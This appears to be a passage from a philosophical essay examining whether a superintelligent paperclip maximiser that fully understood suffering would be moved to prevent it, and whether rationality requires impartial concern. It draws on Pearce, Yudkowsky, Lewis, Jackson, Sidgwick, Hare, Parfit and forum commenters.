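A user called CCC thought the answer would depend on how much weight each scale had. If $H(x)$ is how pleasant outcome $x$ is for the agent, and $\lambda$ is how many paperclips it would give up for one unit of pleasure, a mind with both scales might maximise

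$$U(x)=N(x)+\lambda H(x)$$

CCC describes a hypothetical mind that cares a million times more about paperclips than about pleasure, which makes $\lambda$ one millionth. It would paint if painting pleased it and didn't reduce the number of paperclips. Otherwise its feelings would make almost no difference to what it did. Even if it felt the mill workers' burns as its own, so that they lowered $H$, it would still run the machines hot. It would want to end the burns, as the motivation claim requires, but it would want paperclips more. Pearce needs suffering to outweigh paperclips, and the motivation claim doesn't establish that.

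CCC had also suggested that Clippy might jump out of a vat of acid, since a dissolved machine makes no paperclips, but would stay in it if enough paperclips were at stake. Pearce replied that he meant the feeling of agony, not a warning signal, and that people with neuropathic pain can suffer intensely without their agony signalling anything. This correction is fair, but the point about weights still holds because it applies to feelings too.

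I think there is a better answer to the parity objection than the one Pearce gave.

 

One commenter offered obsessive-compulsive disorder as a human analogue of Clippy's love of paperclips. A woman with the disorder might be unable to bear having her books out of alphabetical order. A friend who fully understands her distress will want to relieve it, perhaps by sorting the books or helping her find a therapist. He cares about her distress, whatever it is about, and doesn't come to value sorted books himself. Similarly, Pearce could fully understand a sentient paperclipper that suffered for lack of paperclips, and want its suffering to end, without caring about paperclips himself.

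This answer works for any mind whose goals matter to it because of how they feel, but not for one to which paperclips matter in some other way. Pearce says the second kind can't exist, because the pleasure-pain axis is the only measure of value in nature. But Yudkowsky put forward the maximiser as a counterexample to that claim, so Pearce can't use the claim as a premise here.

### A sufferer inside the machine

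Kawoomba, another user, tried to show that Clippy would feel pain whether it wanted to or not. *Here comes the Reasoning Inquisition!* (2013), a comment Kawoomba wrote as a mock trial, argues that a powerful enough Clippy can model a human being with almost no error by running a part of itself that functions just as the human does. Kawoomba reasons that Yudkowsky, who doesn't believe in zombies, has to admit that this part feels what the human feels. We say that a human is in pain when part of their brain produces pain, so Kawoomba concludes that we should say the same of Clippy.

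One reply was that Clippy might not need such a faithful copy. Reuben Goodstein devised a procedure that starts from any whole number and produces a sequence that always ends at zero, usually after climbing to enormous values. So a program that prints "0" gives the same final answer as one that works through the whole sequence. Clippy may be able to use a similar shortcut to predict what a burned man will do, without having anything in it that resembles his pain.

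According to the same reply, Clippy would still quite likely contain some beings that suffer, because only a designer who cared about them would take the trouble to keep them out of Clippy's predictions.

But another commenter said that unless the simulated humans had access to Clippy's planning or its motors, it would go on as if it didn't care about their suffering. It might even understand that causing suffering is wrong, but this would affect it no more than painting "suffering is wrong" on a rock would stop the rock from hitting someone's head.

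This seems right as far as action goes. It is less clear whether Clippy as a whole would know how the pain feels. When part of a human brain produces pain, the person can usually attend to it, remember it and complain about it. The simulated man is more like a prisoner in a soundproof cellar. The owner upstairs doesn't feel the prisoner's pain, even if he has a screen that shows the prisoner's pulse. Pearce can say that Clippy, like the owner, has information about the pain but doesn't understand it.

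Pearce can't make much use of Kawoomba's argument himself, though, because it assumes that whatever functions like a person in pain is in pain. He thinks a digital computer that functioned that way would feel no pain.

### Mad pain

Rob asked whether anguish can occur without a wish for it to stop, and whether complete knowledge of a mind requires having its experiences. He thought Pearce might be right about anguish and still wrong about what knowledge requires.

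Rob mentioned a thought experiment by the American philosopher David Lewis about whether pain can be felt without the motive to end it. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis imagined a man who feels pain just as we do, but whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no wish at all to avoid it or get rid of it. Lewis thought such a man was possible. If he was right, a mind can fully feel pain without being moved to end even its own, and the motivation claim is false.

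Lewis's explanation of the madman case supports Yudkowsky less than the case itself does. Lewis held that pain, in creatures of a given kind, is whatever state normally plays a certain role in them. In humans, injury causes that state, and the state makes them want it to stop. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays this role in other people. So pain can fail to motivate an odd individual, but it couldn't have failed to motivate his whole kind from the start. Clippy's kind is machines like it, not humans. If no machine of that kind has a state that makes it recoil from injury, Lewis's account implies that none of them has ever been in pain.

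On Lewis's account, if everybody died except a few madmen, and only the living counted towards what is normal, the madmen would stop being in pain although nothing in them had changed. This strange consequence is harder to accept because Lewis didn't think he was leaving out how pain feels. In the text published with his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, he insists that a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of what it is like. The deaths of strangers could therefore change how a madman feels.

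Pearce would say that a state isn't agony if the subject doesn't mind it, because being disturbing is part of what agony is. The obvious real test cases are patients with pain asymbolia, who report pain that doesn't bother them. Pearce's answer doesn't fit well with his remark to Yudkowsky that heroin gives bliss without desire. If bliss can fail to motivate the person feeling it, a mind could know all about bliss and not be moved to create any.

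People's confidence that pain motivates by how it feels may come from pain and avoidance nearly always occurring together. In an exchange on a University of Southampton blog, Krisztian Gabris imagined a robot that leaves its hand in a fire. Its internal warnings go off, but it doesn't suffer, whereas a human pulls the hand away because it hurts. The reply, *Why a disposition to feel and then to do*, accepts that this is the natural explanation but asks why there should be a feeling at all, when damage could trigger the movement directly. If it could, an agent might avoid fire without feeling anything. Pearce's critics need an example of the reverse, a feeling that doesn't lead to avoidance, and the madman is still their only one.

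### Mary and the stubbed toe

In a 1982 paper, the philosopher Frank Jackson introduced the best-known thought experiment about whether complete knowledge requires experience. He described Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and the brain. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, though he later changed his mind.

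If Jackson's original argument was right, Pearce's claim about understanding is right too, or mostly right. Clippy would be missing a truth about pain, just as Mary is missing one about colour before she first sees it.

Clippy doesn't need to know what pain feels like to maximise paperclips, though. Before Mary leaves her black-and-white room, she can predict everything anyone will ever say or do about red, including her own gasp when she opens the door. A Clippy that knew as much about pain would have all the correct probabilities for calculating how many paperclips to expect from each action.

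Lewis didn't think Mary was missing any facts. He argued in the *Postscript* that knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities, such as imagining it or recognising it when it comes again. A person can read everything written about swimming and still not be able to swim, and we don't say she has missed a fact about water. If Lewis is right, Clippy lacks certain abilities, and Pearce is wrong to call it ignorant of nature.

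Mary's case is about colour, which rarely moves people to act. Suppose instead that she has spent her life under an anaesthetic and has learned all there is to know about pain from books. The anaesthetic wears off and she stubs her toe. Now she knows what pain is like, and she badly wants it to stop. An hour later the pain is gone. She still knows what it is like, but she no longer feels any urgency. How she uses that knowledge depends on her character. It may make her kinder to people in pain or, if she is a torturer, better at causing it.

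At least some knowledge of how pain feels can therefore outlast both the pain and the urge to end it. Pearce can reply that Mary's memory is a faded copy, and that she fully understood the pain only while her toe hurt. This may well be true of human memory, but it implies that understanding agony fully means being in agony, in which case his argument is no longer about knowledge in any ordinary sense.

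Rob also suggested that a mind might accurately represent one feeling with a different one. A map can represent the heights of mountains with shades of brown, and perhaps a mind could similarly represent every degree of agony with a feeling that isn't painful. No one on the thread, including Pearce, established whether this is possible.

### The premises that neither side has proved

Yudkowsky told Pearce that his argument required some stage at which a fact determines what a mind does, however that mind is built, and that Pearce had not explained how this would happen. Yudkowsky had been making the general point for years. In his earlier post *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he asks why people are frightened by the thought that some possible minds might never agree with them.

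People who care about suffering can think this too. HogNotes' *Worlds of Suffering* (2008) is an interview with Alan Dawrst, who writes mostly about suffering and wants people to do more about it. Asked why anyone should care about suffering other than their own, he could say only that many people do and that he was thankful for it, and he didn't think he had anything to say to a paperclip maximiser.

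Pearce's theory of binding might supply the missing step in his argument. If a full-spectrum superintelligence has to unite everything it knows in one experience, it can't keep the pain separate from its planning. That would be a real argument against the quarantined simulation, and it is a pity that Pearce didn't develop it on the thread. It still wouldn't be enough, because a unified mind can feel pain and put another goal first. CCC, who has a unified mind as far as anyone knows, feels the needle when giving blood and holds still. Pearce needs to show that a mind which shares another's agony will give it priority over everything else it wants, and every argument he has given for this assumes that only pleasure and pain can matter.

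Yudkowsky has not proved that there is "nothing left" for Clippy to understand. He would need to show that a complete description of how a brain works includes what it is like to have one. He gives a plausible account of why happiness would seem compelling if it did, and says that people who can't explain the pull of happiness shouldn't be confident that he is wrong. This is reasonable, but he hasn't given a full explanation either, and the Mary thought experiment is still a problem for anyone who thinks giving one will be easy.

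His argument still holds even if he is wrong on this point, however. If Clippy doesn't know something about pain, it isn't a full-spectrum superintelligence, but it still predicts, plans and makes paperclips. Pearce needs a reason why shared agony must override a mind's other goals. Without one, a mind could fully meet his standard of understanding and still leave the machines running.

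## Does rationality require impartial concern? The arguments for and against

Even if a mind can share another creature's pain and still put its other goals first, Pearce could be right that such a mind would be irrational. He was defending this impartiality claim when he complained about Jane and her hamburger.

### Jane, Jill and the cow

In comments reprinted on HedWeb, Pearce contrasts Jane with Jill, who weighs everyone's preferences, including the cow's, before she acts. Suppose that either woman would get 2 units of satisfaction from a beef burger and 1 from a vegetable burger, and that her order determines whether the cow dies and loses 100 units.

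| | Diner | Cow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef burger | 2 | −100 | −98 |
| Vegetable burger | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Jane orders the beef because her utility function contains only the diner's column, while Jill orders the vegetable burger because hers contains the sum of the columns. Both maximise expected utility, so the axioms permit either choice. Pearce doesn't deny this, but says the dispute is about whose preferences belong in the function.

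Jill's method, unlike Jane's, also needs a way to match the cow's units to her own, and the axioms don't supply one. If we divide all the cow's numbers by a thousand, they represent its preferences just as well, but the cow now loses only 0.1 if Jill orders beef, and the sum for beef is 1.9. Jill would therefore switch to beef, though Jane's order wouldn't change. To avoid this, Jill has to assume there is a fact about how strong the cow's preference is compared with her own. This is easy to believe when the comparison is between a violent death and a slight difference in taste.

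Pearce conceded that anyone can define "rational" so that other people's preferences don't count, but asked why we should adopt Jane's usage. He supported his own usage with two more cases.

In the first, Jane and Jill live in a slaveholding society. Both want a comfortable life and know that their slaves want freedom even more strongly. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane keeps hers, reasoning that they have no means of getting what they want. Pearce asks whether Jane is an ideal rational agent or is just practising realpolitik.

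In the second example, Jill is wondering whether to spend her savings. Pensioner Jill, the old woman she will become, has a strong preference not to be destitute. Jill can't feel that preference now, any more than she can feel her slaves' preference for freedom, but she would be foolish to ignore it. Pearce says she needn't be a moral realist to take either preference into account.

He is right that Jill can weigh preferences by their strength without believing in moral facts. But he also thinks Jane is making a mistake, even though she has what she wants and knows how to keep it. He is making a claim about what she should want, regardless of what she does want. Anyone who doubts that there are such truths about morality will probably doubt that there are any about rationality.

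The slaveholding case also gives Pearce limited help, because most readers will condemn Jane as unjust before they ask whether she is irrational. Another user, IlyaShpitser, told Pearce that someone who privileges her own preferences is at most a bastard. Pearce asked whether someone who steals from her own pension fund is an even bigger bastard, or irrational.

### Now and later, me and you

This is a good question, and it leads to the parity argument:

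1. It is irrational to give a preference less weight merely because one will have it later.
2. Whose preference it is matters no more to reason than when someone has it.
3. So it is irrational to give a preference less weight merely because it is someone else's.

Most people accept the first premise, but it isn't part of standard decision theory. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, observes that the standard theory requires agents to privilege their perspective at the time of decision. If young Jill doesn't care about Pensioner Jill, she can spend the money without violating any axiom. So Pearce can't rely on the primer for the claim that raiding one's pension is irrational.

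In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874; 7th ed. 1907), Sidgwick finds a self-evident element in both prudence, which requires equal concern for all parts of one's life, and benevolence, which requires equal concern for everyone's good. He notes that both are open to the same kind of doubt. If a utilitarian has to explain why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, an egoist should have to explain why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year.

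Sidgwick didn't conclude that egoism was irrational. He thought the distinction between one person and another was real and fundamental. (Some philosophers deny this, and if they are right, the second premise is easier to accept.) The proof he offered the egoist works only if the egoist says that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because he must then admit that other people's happiness is equally good from that point of view. Sidgwick had no argument to persuade an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness.

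This left Sidgwick with what he called the dualism of practical reason. It seemed reasonable to him to seek one's own greatest happiness and also reasonable to seek everyone's, but sometimes one can't do both. He found that the law, public opinion and a good conscience together don't always make doing one's duty best for one's own happiness. A just God could ensure that it always was, but Sidgwick didn't think ethics could prove that there was one, and he ended his first edition with the word "failure".

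Sidgwick treats both egoism and benevolence as axioms, but he also requires that an axiom not conflict with any other truth. If the two really conflict, at least one of them isn't an axiom, but the requirement doesn't tell us which one to drop.

G. E. Moore argued that egoism makes no sense. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he took up Sidgwick's remark that a man might accept benevolence and still think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness. Moore replied that if the man's happiness is good, it is part of the good of the universe, so everyone has a reason to promote it. He thought nothing could be good only "for him" in the way the egoist needs. But the egoist can talk about reasons instead of goodness. Two runners can each have a reason to finish first without thinking that the other should slow down to help.

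In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to rule out reasons that apply only to the person whose interests are at stake. He thought that someone who doesn't care about his future fails to see the present as one time among others, all equally real, and that someone who doesn't care about other people similarly fails to see himself as one person among others, all equally real. Nagel relied on the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" A man whose foot is under someone's heel resents it as well as disliking it, because he thinks the other person has a reason to move. If his pain gives the other person a reason, then other people's pain gives him reasons too.

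This is a good argument against anyone who feels resentment, which is nearly everyone. An egoist could escape it by never feeling resentment. He would push the other person off his foot while thinking that she had no reason to get off it herself. He could also agree that she is as real as he is, since that belief doesn't commit him to sharing her aims. Nagel himself later accepted that some reasons belong only to particular agents.

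In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that the parity argument can run in the opposite direction. Egoism, which he called the Self-interest Theory, requires an agent to favour himself over others but forbids him to favour the present over the future. Parfit thought it was a mistake to treat persons and times differently in this way. Anyone deciding what to do asks "What should I do now?", and "I" picks out a person in much the same way that "now" picks out a time. If a reason can have force for me and not for you, it can have force for me now and not for me later. Parfit called this the appeal to full relativity.

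So some critics argue that the egoist should be neutral between people because he is neutral between times, while others argue that he needn't be neutral between times because he already favours himself over other people. If parity holds, egoism is hard to defend, but Jane can respond by giving up prudence and continuing to eat beef. She would then say that whether people have reason to save for their old age depends on whether they care about it.

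Two more of Parfit's cases make it doubtful that people accept full neutrality even within one life. In the first, a man's strongest desire for fifty years is to save Venice, and he pays into a fund for it. Then his taste in architecture changes and he stops caring. If only the strength of a preference matters, and not when he has it, his old desire should still count and perhaps he should keep paying, but few people would think so. In the second, a patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he had a very long, painful operation yesterday or is about to have a short one. Most people would hope they had already had the long one, even though this would mean more pain in their lives overall.

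The two biases also differ in whom they harm. Suppose that on Monday Jill pays a fee to lock up her savings, and on Friday, when the shops are in front of her, she pays another to unlock them. She has lost both fees for nothing, and she can see that she has done badly by her own standards. (Not every bias towards the present has this result, since someone who discounts the future at a constant rate never reverses her plans.) Jane's bias harms the cow, but it doesn't make Jane do badly by her own standards.

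On the forum, khafra defended treating each person as a separate agent in a similar way. We could call the woman who raids her pension a thief if we treated each moment of a life as a separate agent, or call an ordinary thief stupid if we treated all sentient beings as one agent. Khafra thought that we choose persons because they can reproduce and make enforceable contracts, while a future self and all sentient beings together can't. This explains why the convention is useful, but Pearce was asking whether it is rational to care only about oneself.

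### Hare's archangel

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued for impartiality without an analogy with time. His *Moral Thinking* (1981) describes an archangel, a being with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. The archangel is the closest counterpart in academic philosophy to Pearce's superintelligence. Hare thought moral judgements were prescriptions, something like commands that apply to everyone, rather than descriptions of facts. If his argument works, Pearce is right that impartiality doesn't need moral realism.

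Hare argues that to know your preferences, I must fully represent what it is like to be you, with your wants. If I do, I will now want those wants satisfied in the imaginary case where I am in your place, as strongly as you do. He also argues that if I say I ought to do something to you, I have to say that someone ought to do it to me if we swap places. I therefore have to reconcile my own preference with my copy of yours, which I do by following the stronger one.

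In Hare's example, I want to park my car and your bicycle is in the way. If my preference for parking has a strength of 5 and your preference for leaving the bicycle alone has a strength of 2, I should move the bicycle. If your preference had a strength of 8, I should park elsewhere. I don't have to add up two people's utilities, because both preferences are now mine.

The argument depends heavily on full representation. In his comments on HedWeb, Pearce illustrates what this rules out by describing a person with a brain electrode that makes everything seem funny, even their own child drowning. The scene itself seems funny to this person, but the amusement misrepresents what is happening to the child. Hare's archangel would know the child's terror without this distortion.

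Hare's starting point is plausible for pain, which people generally don't want to suffer in any hypothetical case, but less plausible for preferences in general. A tolerant man can imagine joining a sect and wanting to burn heretics. He can know exactly how strong that wish would be and still want someone to stop him if he ever has it. So fully understanding a preference doesn't always lead us to want it satisfied, even when it would be our own.

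The argument is most vulnerable where it moves from the imaginary case to the actual one. A goalkeeper facing a penalty may know exactly how much the striker wants to score, and may want just as strongly to score if he ever takes a penalty himself. He still tries to save this one, because he is not the one taking it. His two preferences concern different situations, so he can consistently hold both.

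In the same way, Jane can prefer, with a strength of 100, that nobody kill her for a burger if she is the cow. She knows her chance of being the cow is zero, so this conditional preference has no effect on her expected utility. If she had an even chance of being either, the beef would be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49 to her, and the vegetable burger 0.5. She should choose the vegetable burger whenever her chance of being the cow is more than 1 in 101. The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism by asking what people would choose if they were this uncertain about who they were.

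Hare relies on the word "ought" to close this gap, and it does seem odd to say that I ought to kill the cow but that nobody ought to kill me if I were in its place. However, Hare admitted that someone can refuse to make moral judgements. This amoralist can have perfect knowledge and reason without error while never saying that he "ought" to do anything in Hare's sense. Hare gave prudent people some reasons not to be amoralists, but these depend on living among other people. A paperclip maximiser, which has no use for "ought" except when talking to humans, could remain an amoralist indefinitely.

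### Reasons that begin with what an agent wants

David Hume denied that reason requires either prudence or benevolence. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that a man who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger is not going against reason. Nor is a man who ruins himself to spare a stranger some slight discomfort, or who knowingly picks a smaller good for himself over a greater one. Unlike Sidgwick's egoist, Hume did not accept the requirement of prudence, so the parity argument gives him no reason to accept the requirement of benevolence.

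Hume wasn't recommending any of this. He thought most people are naturally sympathetic, and that nobody would tread as willingly on a stranger's gouty toes as on the pavement. He argued that a desire is contrary to reason only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that don't work.

Bernard Williams developed a similar view in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He held that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from what he already cares about. Deliberation can correct mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol in his glass, even if he thinks it is gin. But if a man is cruel to his wife and nothing he cares about would lead him to stop, Williams thought we could call him brutal or selfish but could not truly say that he had a reason to be kinder.

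Williams allowed imagination to play a part in deliberation, which gives Pearce a possible argument. A diner who vividly imagines what happens in a slaughterhouse may find that she no longer wants the burger, and on Williams's view she may then have had a reason to skip it all along. This could well be true of many actual diners, but it depends on their other motivations, and Pearce needs it to be true of every possible mind.

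On the forum, a user called Kyre proposed an apparent counterexample called Cow Satan, who has experienced slaughter in simulation and studied it for centuries. He understands a cow's wish to live better than any cow does, but gives that wish zero weight. Pearce replied that Cow Satan is impossible, for the same reason that people with mirror-touch synaesthesia don't wantonly hurt each other. This reply repeats the claim that understanding another's experience motivates concern for it. The impartiality claim also implies that Cow Satan would be irrational if he could exist, and Pearce doesn't explain what error he would be making.

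Sharon Street has argued that there may be no error. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a man imagined by Parfit who cares about his pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit took him to be plainly irrational. Street suggests that people agree because they picture someone like themselves with one mad gap in his concerns. If we imagine in detail someone whose feelings, plans and foresight all fit this pattern, he seems very alien, but it is harder to say that he is making a mistake. She says the same about an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer.

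Defenders of impartiality can answer that Caligula's aim is still terrible, and that we should be more confident of this than of any theory that links reasons to desires. Perhaps we should, but Street can agree that his aim is terrible by our standards and that we have excellent reasons to stop him, because she denies only that he has made a mistake by his own standards.

### Bargains and correlated choices

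Self-interest can also lead to concern for others, because egoists often do badly when they deal with one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose they each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so two egoists end up with 1 each when they could have had 2.

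David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known attempt to derive morality from this problem. He compares people who always take the best option for themselves with people who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. Suppose that half the population is of each type. Cooperative people recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise don't cooperate, and opportunists fool them 20% of the time. On average, using the payoffs above:

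- a cooperative person gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.3
- an opportunist gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

Cooperative people therefore do better. If opportunists could fool people 30% of the time, the figures would be 1.25 and 1.3, and opportunists would do better. So Gauthier's argument depends on people being able to tell at least roughly what others are like.

This theory would give some protection to the slaves in Pearce's example. They can make agreements, and Gauthier requires fair bargaining to start from a position without coercion, partly because people have no reason to keep a forced bargain once the force is gone. The theory wouldn't protect the cow, because it can't make agreements or withhold its cooperation. Gauthier openly accepted that animals fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. A superintelligence with nothing to gain from humans might exclude them for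 the same reason.

Some decision theorists propose a different basis for cooperation, which doesn't require agreements or even contact. Suppose Jane plays the prisoner's dilemma against someone who thinks so much like her that they make the same choice 90% of the time. If she treats her own choice as evidence of the other's, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to her and not cooperating is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. By this reasoning, she should cooperate as long as their choices match more than 75% of the time. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in the 1980s.

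Many decision theorists reject superrationality. They say that Jane can't affect the other player's choice, and that she gets 1 more by not cooperating whatever the other player does. The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem, which involves a very reliable predictor and which crazy88 discusses at length. Even if superrationality is correct, it gives Jane no reason to spare the cow, because the cow isn't making a choice that resembles hers.

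The cow could still benefit indirectly. Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), argues that an agent should give some weight to the values of distant agents who reason as it does, because they will then probably do the same for its values. If some of them care about cows, the agent has a reason to be kind to cows. How much the cow counted would depend on how many of these agents cared about cows and how much power they had, not on how much the cow suffered.

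### Is Jane under an illusion?

Pearce himself argues that Jane's sense of being at the centre of the world is an illusion. In the comments on HedWeb, he says that evolution gave us this sense because it helped our ancestors spread their genes. Jane feels her own craving vividly but not the cow's terror, and she mistakes this limit on what she can know for a fact about what matters.

If he is right, Jane is irrational even by Hume's standard, since her preference rests on a false belief. She might think that the cow doesn't much mind dying, or that her pleasure is greater than its pain. Slaveholders told themselves similar things, and correcting such beliefs would change what many people do. She might even think that the universe cares more about her than about cows. But suppose she believes none of this. She thinks she is one animal among billions and that the cow's loss is far greater than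 her gain, and she still wants the burger. Yudkowsky told Pearce that Jane has no false beliefs about being special and is just acting on a different goal.

Pearce comes close to admitting this when he says that "some deluded folk" may really believe they are the centre of the universe, which implies that others don't. A sailor knows that a distant ship only looks small, and he makes no mistake as long as he steers by its true size. Jane can also know the true size of the cow's suffering, but while the sailor needs to know the ship's size to avoid a collision, Jane may have no aim to which the size of the suffering is relevant.

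Pearce could say that her preference would disappear if she had direct access to the cow's mind, and that it therefore depends on ignorance, even if not on a false belief. But limited access can't explain all partiality. A father has no more direct access to his daughter's toothache than to the toothache of the girl next door, yet he cares more about his daughter's. Pearce himself attributes this to kin selection, the tendency of evolution to favour those who help their relatives. Telepathy might make the father care more about the neighbour's child, but it wouldn't obviously make him care about both girls equally.

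### Evolution and the egoist

An argument from evolution may be better than the one about illusion. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer proposed it in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012) to resolve Sidgwick's dualism. They argue that the egoist has no good grounds for thinking he has most reason to favour himself, rather than that he has a false picture of the world.

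De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that a belief is suspect if we would hold it whether or not it were true. Natural selection would lead creatures like us to think that we have special reason to look after ourselves and our children, even if we had no such reason, because those who thought so left more descendants. But equal concern for distant strangers doesn't help a person pass on their genes. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that we arrived at it by using our general capacity to reason, as we did with higher mathematics. They conclude that the evolutionary explanation undermines the egoist's principle but not the principle of benevolence.

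Guy Kahane replied in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that this argument would discredit too many beliefs. Evolution explains our belief that suffering is bad at least as easily as it explains egoism, since animals that didn't mind injury would soon have died. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, we should give up the belief that suffering is bad, and we would no longer know what impartial benevolence should promote. If we can defend that belief despite its origin, the egoist may be able to defend egoism in the same way.

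De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer, as Pearce does, that people know agony is bad by being in it and don't need to trust an evolved intuition. This is reasonable for one's own agony, but it only shows a person how bad the agony is for them, which an egoist already accepts. In *Evolution and Utilitarianism* (2018), François Jaquet suggested instead letting each subject's well-being depend on what that subject wants, so that nobody has to claim that pain is bad in itself. This would suit the version of Pearce's argument that compares the strength of preferences, but not his view that the pleasure-pain axis is the measure of all value.

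The evolutionary argument raises two further problems for Pearce. It is an objection to a belief about reasons, but Jane may simply want the burger without holding any such belief. It also works only if there are truths about what people have reason to do, which evolved beliefs can get wrong, and that is very close to the realism that Pearce says he can do without.

Sidgwick's problem remains open. *Sidgwick's Ethics* (Skelton 2025) is still assessing Sidgwick's arguments for rational egoism and for the dualism. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit accepted a milder form of the dualism. He thought that when one act would be best for everyone and another would be best for oneself or one's family, it is often rational to do either. But he didn't think that favoring oneself was always rational, because he found it hard to believe that anyone could rationally let a million people die to avoid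 a minute's discomfort.

A view like this could still rule out Jane's order. Suppose she counts her own satisfaction $k$ times as heavily as the cow's. The beef is then worth $2k-100$ and the vegetable burger is worth $k$, so she should order the beef only if $k$ is greater than 100. Pearce's objection to the hamburger therefore requires only a limit on how far a rational agent may favour herself, which is much easier to believe than that she may not favour herself at all.

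## Arguments from personal identity

Jane can favour herself without thinking that the world revolves around her. But she does seem to assume that there is a Jane who orders the burger, will still be there to eat it, and will never be the cow. If no such lasting self exists, her preference may rest on a false belief after all. The argument runs:

1. It makes sense to favour my own experiences only if some important fact separates them from everyone else's.
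2. The only fact that could do this is that they all belong to one self, which lasts as long as I do and which nobody else shares.
3. There is no such self.
4. So it makes no sense to favour my own experiences.

Pearce is sympathetic to the third step. He calls belief in enduring "metaphysical egos" problematic and warns against assuming that a superintelligence would respect our commonsense notions of identity over time. In his comments on HedWeb, he accuses Jane of privileging "one particular here-and-now", which is much shorter than a person's life.

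Pearce also points out that the same notions of identity underlie a judgement most people would make, that it would be unfriendly for a superintelligence to turn all existing creatures into uniformly blissful matter. If creatures have no lasting selves, they have less reason to favour themselves, but the objection to replacing them is also weaker.

Kolak, in *I Am You* (2004), gave names to three views of the self:

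- Closed individualism: each person has one self, which lasts through life and is distinct from everyone else's.
- Empty individualism: nobody has a lasting self. Each brief experience has its own subject, which goes when the experience goes.
- Open individualism: there is only one subject, and it has every experience that anyone has.

Closed individualism is the common-sense view. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid defended it by saying that he was the lasting thing that had his thoughts and feelings, not the thoughts and feelings themselves, which change every moment. If he was right, the argument against Jane fails at its third step, but egoism doesn't follow. Two people can have entirely separate selves and still have as much reason to relieve each other's pain as their own. A lasting self would distinguish the egoist's experiences from other people's, but he would still have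 to explain why he should care only about his own.

### Parfit's divided man

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit defended reductionism about persons, the view that a person's existence consists in a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no further fact about who the person is. One of his main arguments for it concerns a man whose body is dying, and whose two identical brothers have healthy bodies but ruined brains. Surgeons put one half of the man's brain into each brother's body. If either half can support his whole mental life, two people wake up, each with his character and apparent memories of his childhood.

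If the surgeons had transplanted one half and destroyed the other, most of us would say that the man had survived. With both transplants there seem to be four possibilities:

- He survives as neither. But then a double success counts as a failure, since either half would have been enough alone.
- He survives as the one on the left. But nothing about the left one makes him a better candidate than the right one.
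- He survives as the one on the right, which faces the same difficulty.
- He survives as both. But the two can live in different cities and never meet, so they don't seem to be one person.

Parfit thought it best to say that the man survives as neither, and that this hardly matters, because the man's relation to each of the two contains everything worth wanting in ordinary survival. So what matters is psychological connection, such as memory, character and carrying out earlier plans, rather than identity. A person has a great deal of this connection with himself tomorrow and much less with himself in forty years.

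Kolak classes Parfit as an empty individualist, along with Hume and the Buddha. This is slightly imprecise, because Parfit thought that persons last through time, much as nations do. In his view, a person's continued existence consists of nothing more than connected events.

### What momentary subjects owe one another

Reductionism makes it harder to see why prudence should be special. Suppose I can pay a dentist today to avoid a toothache next year. If there are only momentary subjects, the subject who pays will no longer exist when the benefit comes. The table shows the weights that three agents would give to equally bad pains.

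| | This moment's pain | My pain next year | A stranger's pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary egoist | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Egoist of the moment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Empty individualism is a problem for the ordinary egoist, who treats next year's subject as himself even though that subject is as distinct from today's as a stranger is. But, like the parity argument, it gives us no way to choose between the other two agents. It doesn't even exclude a perfectly impartial agent who gives every pain a weight of 0.

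A strictly selfish momentary subject would have almost no reason to do anything. Even ordering a burger would not benefit it, because a later subject would eat the burger. So if Jane has a reason to order one, she must already care about a subject other than her present one, and Pearce can ask why her concern stops at her own later selves.

A person can care more about her future selves than about a cow because they will remember her day and carry out her plans, and the cow won't. Like parents who care more about their own children, she makes no factual mistake in doing so.

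The Buddhist monk Śāntideva argued for weighing everyone's suffering impartially in the eighth century. In the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, he considers someone who ignores other people's suffering because it doesn't hurt him. Śāntideva replies that the person's own future suffering doesn't hurt him now either, yet he guards against it. Since suffering has no owner, Śāntideva concludes, we should prevent it simply because it is suffering. If someone asks why we should prevent any suffering, he answers that nobody disputes that we should, and that if we should prevent any, we should prevent it all. This is a powerful reply to anyone who admits that suffering is bad whoever has it, but it depends on that premise, which is about badness rather than selves.

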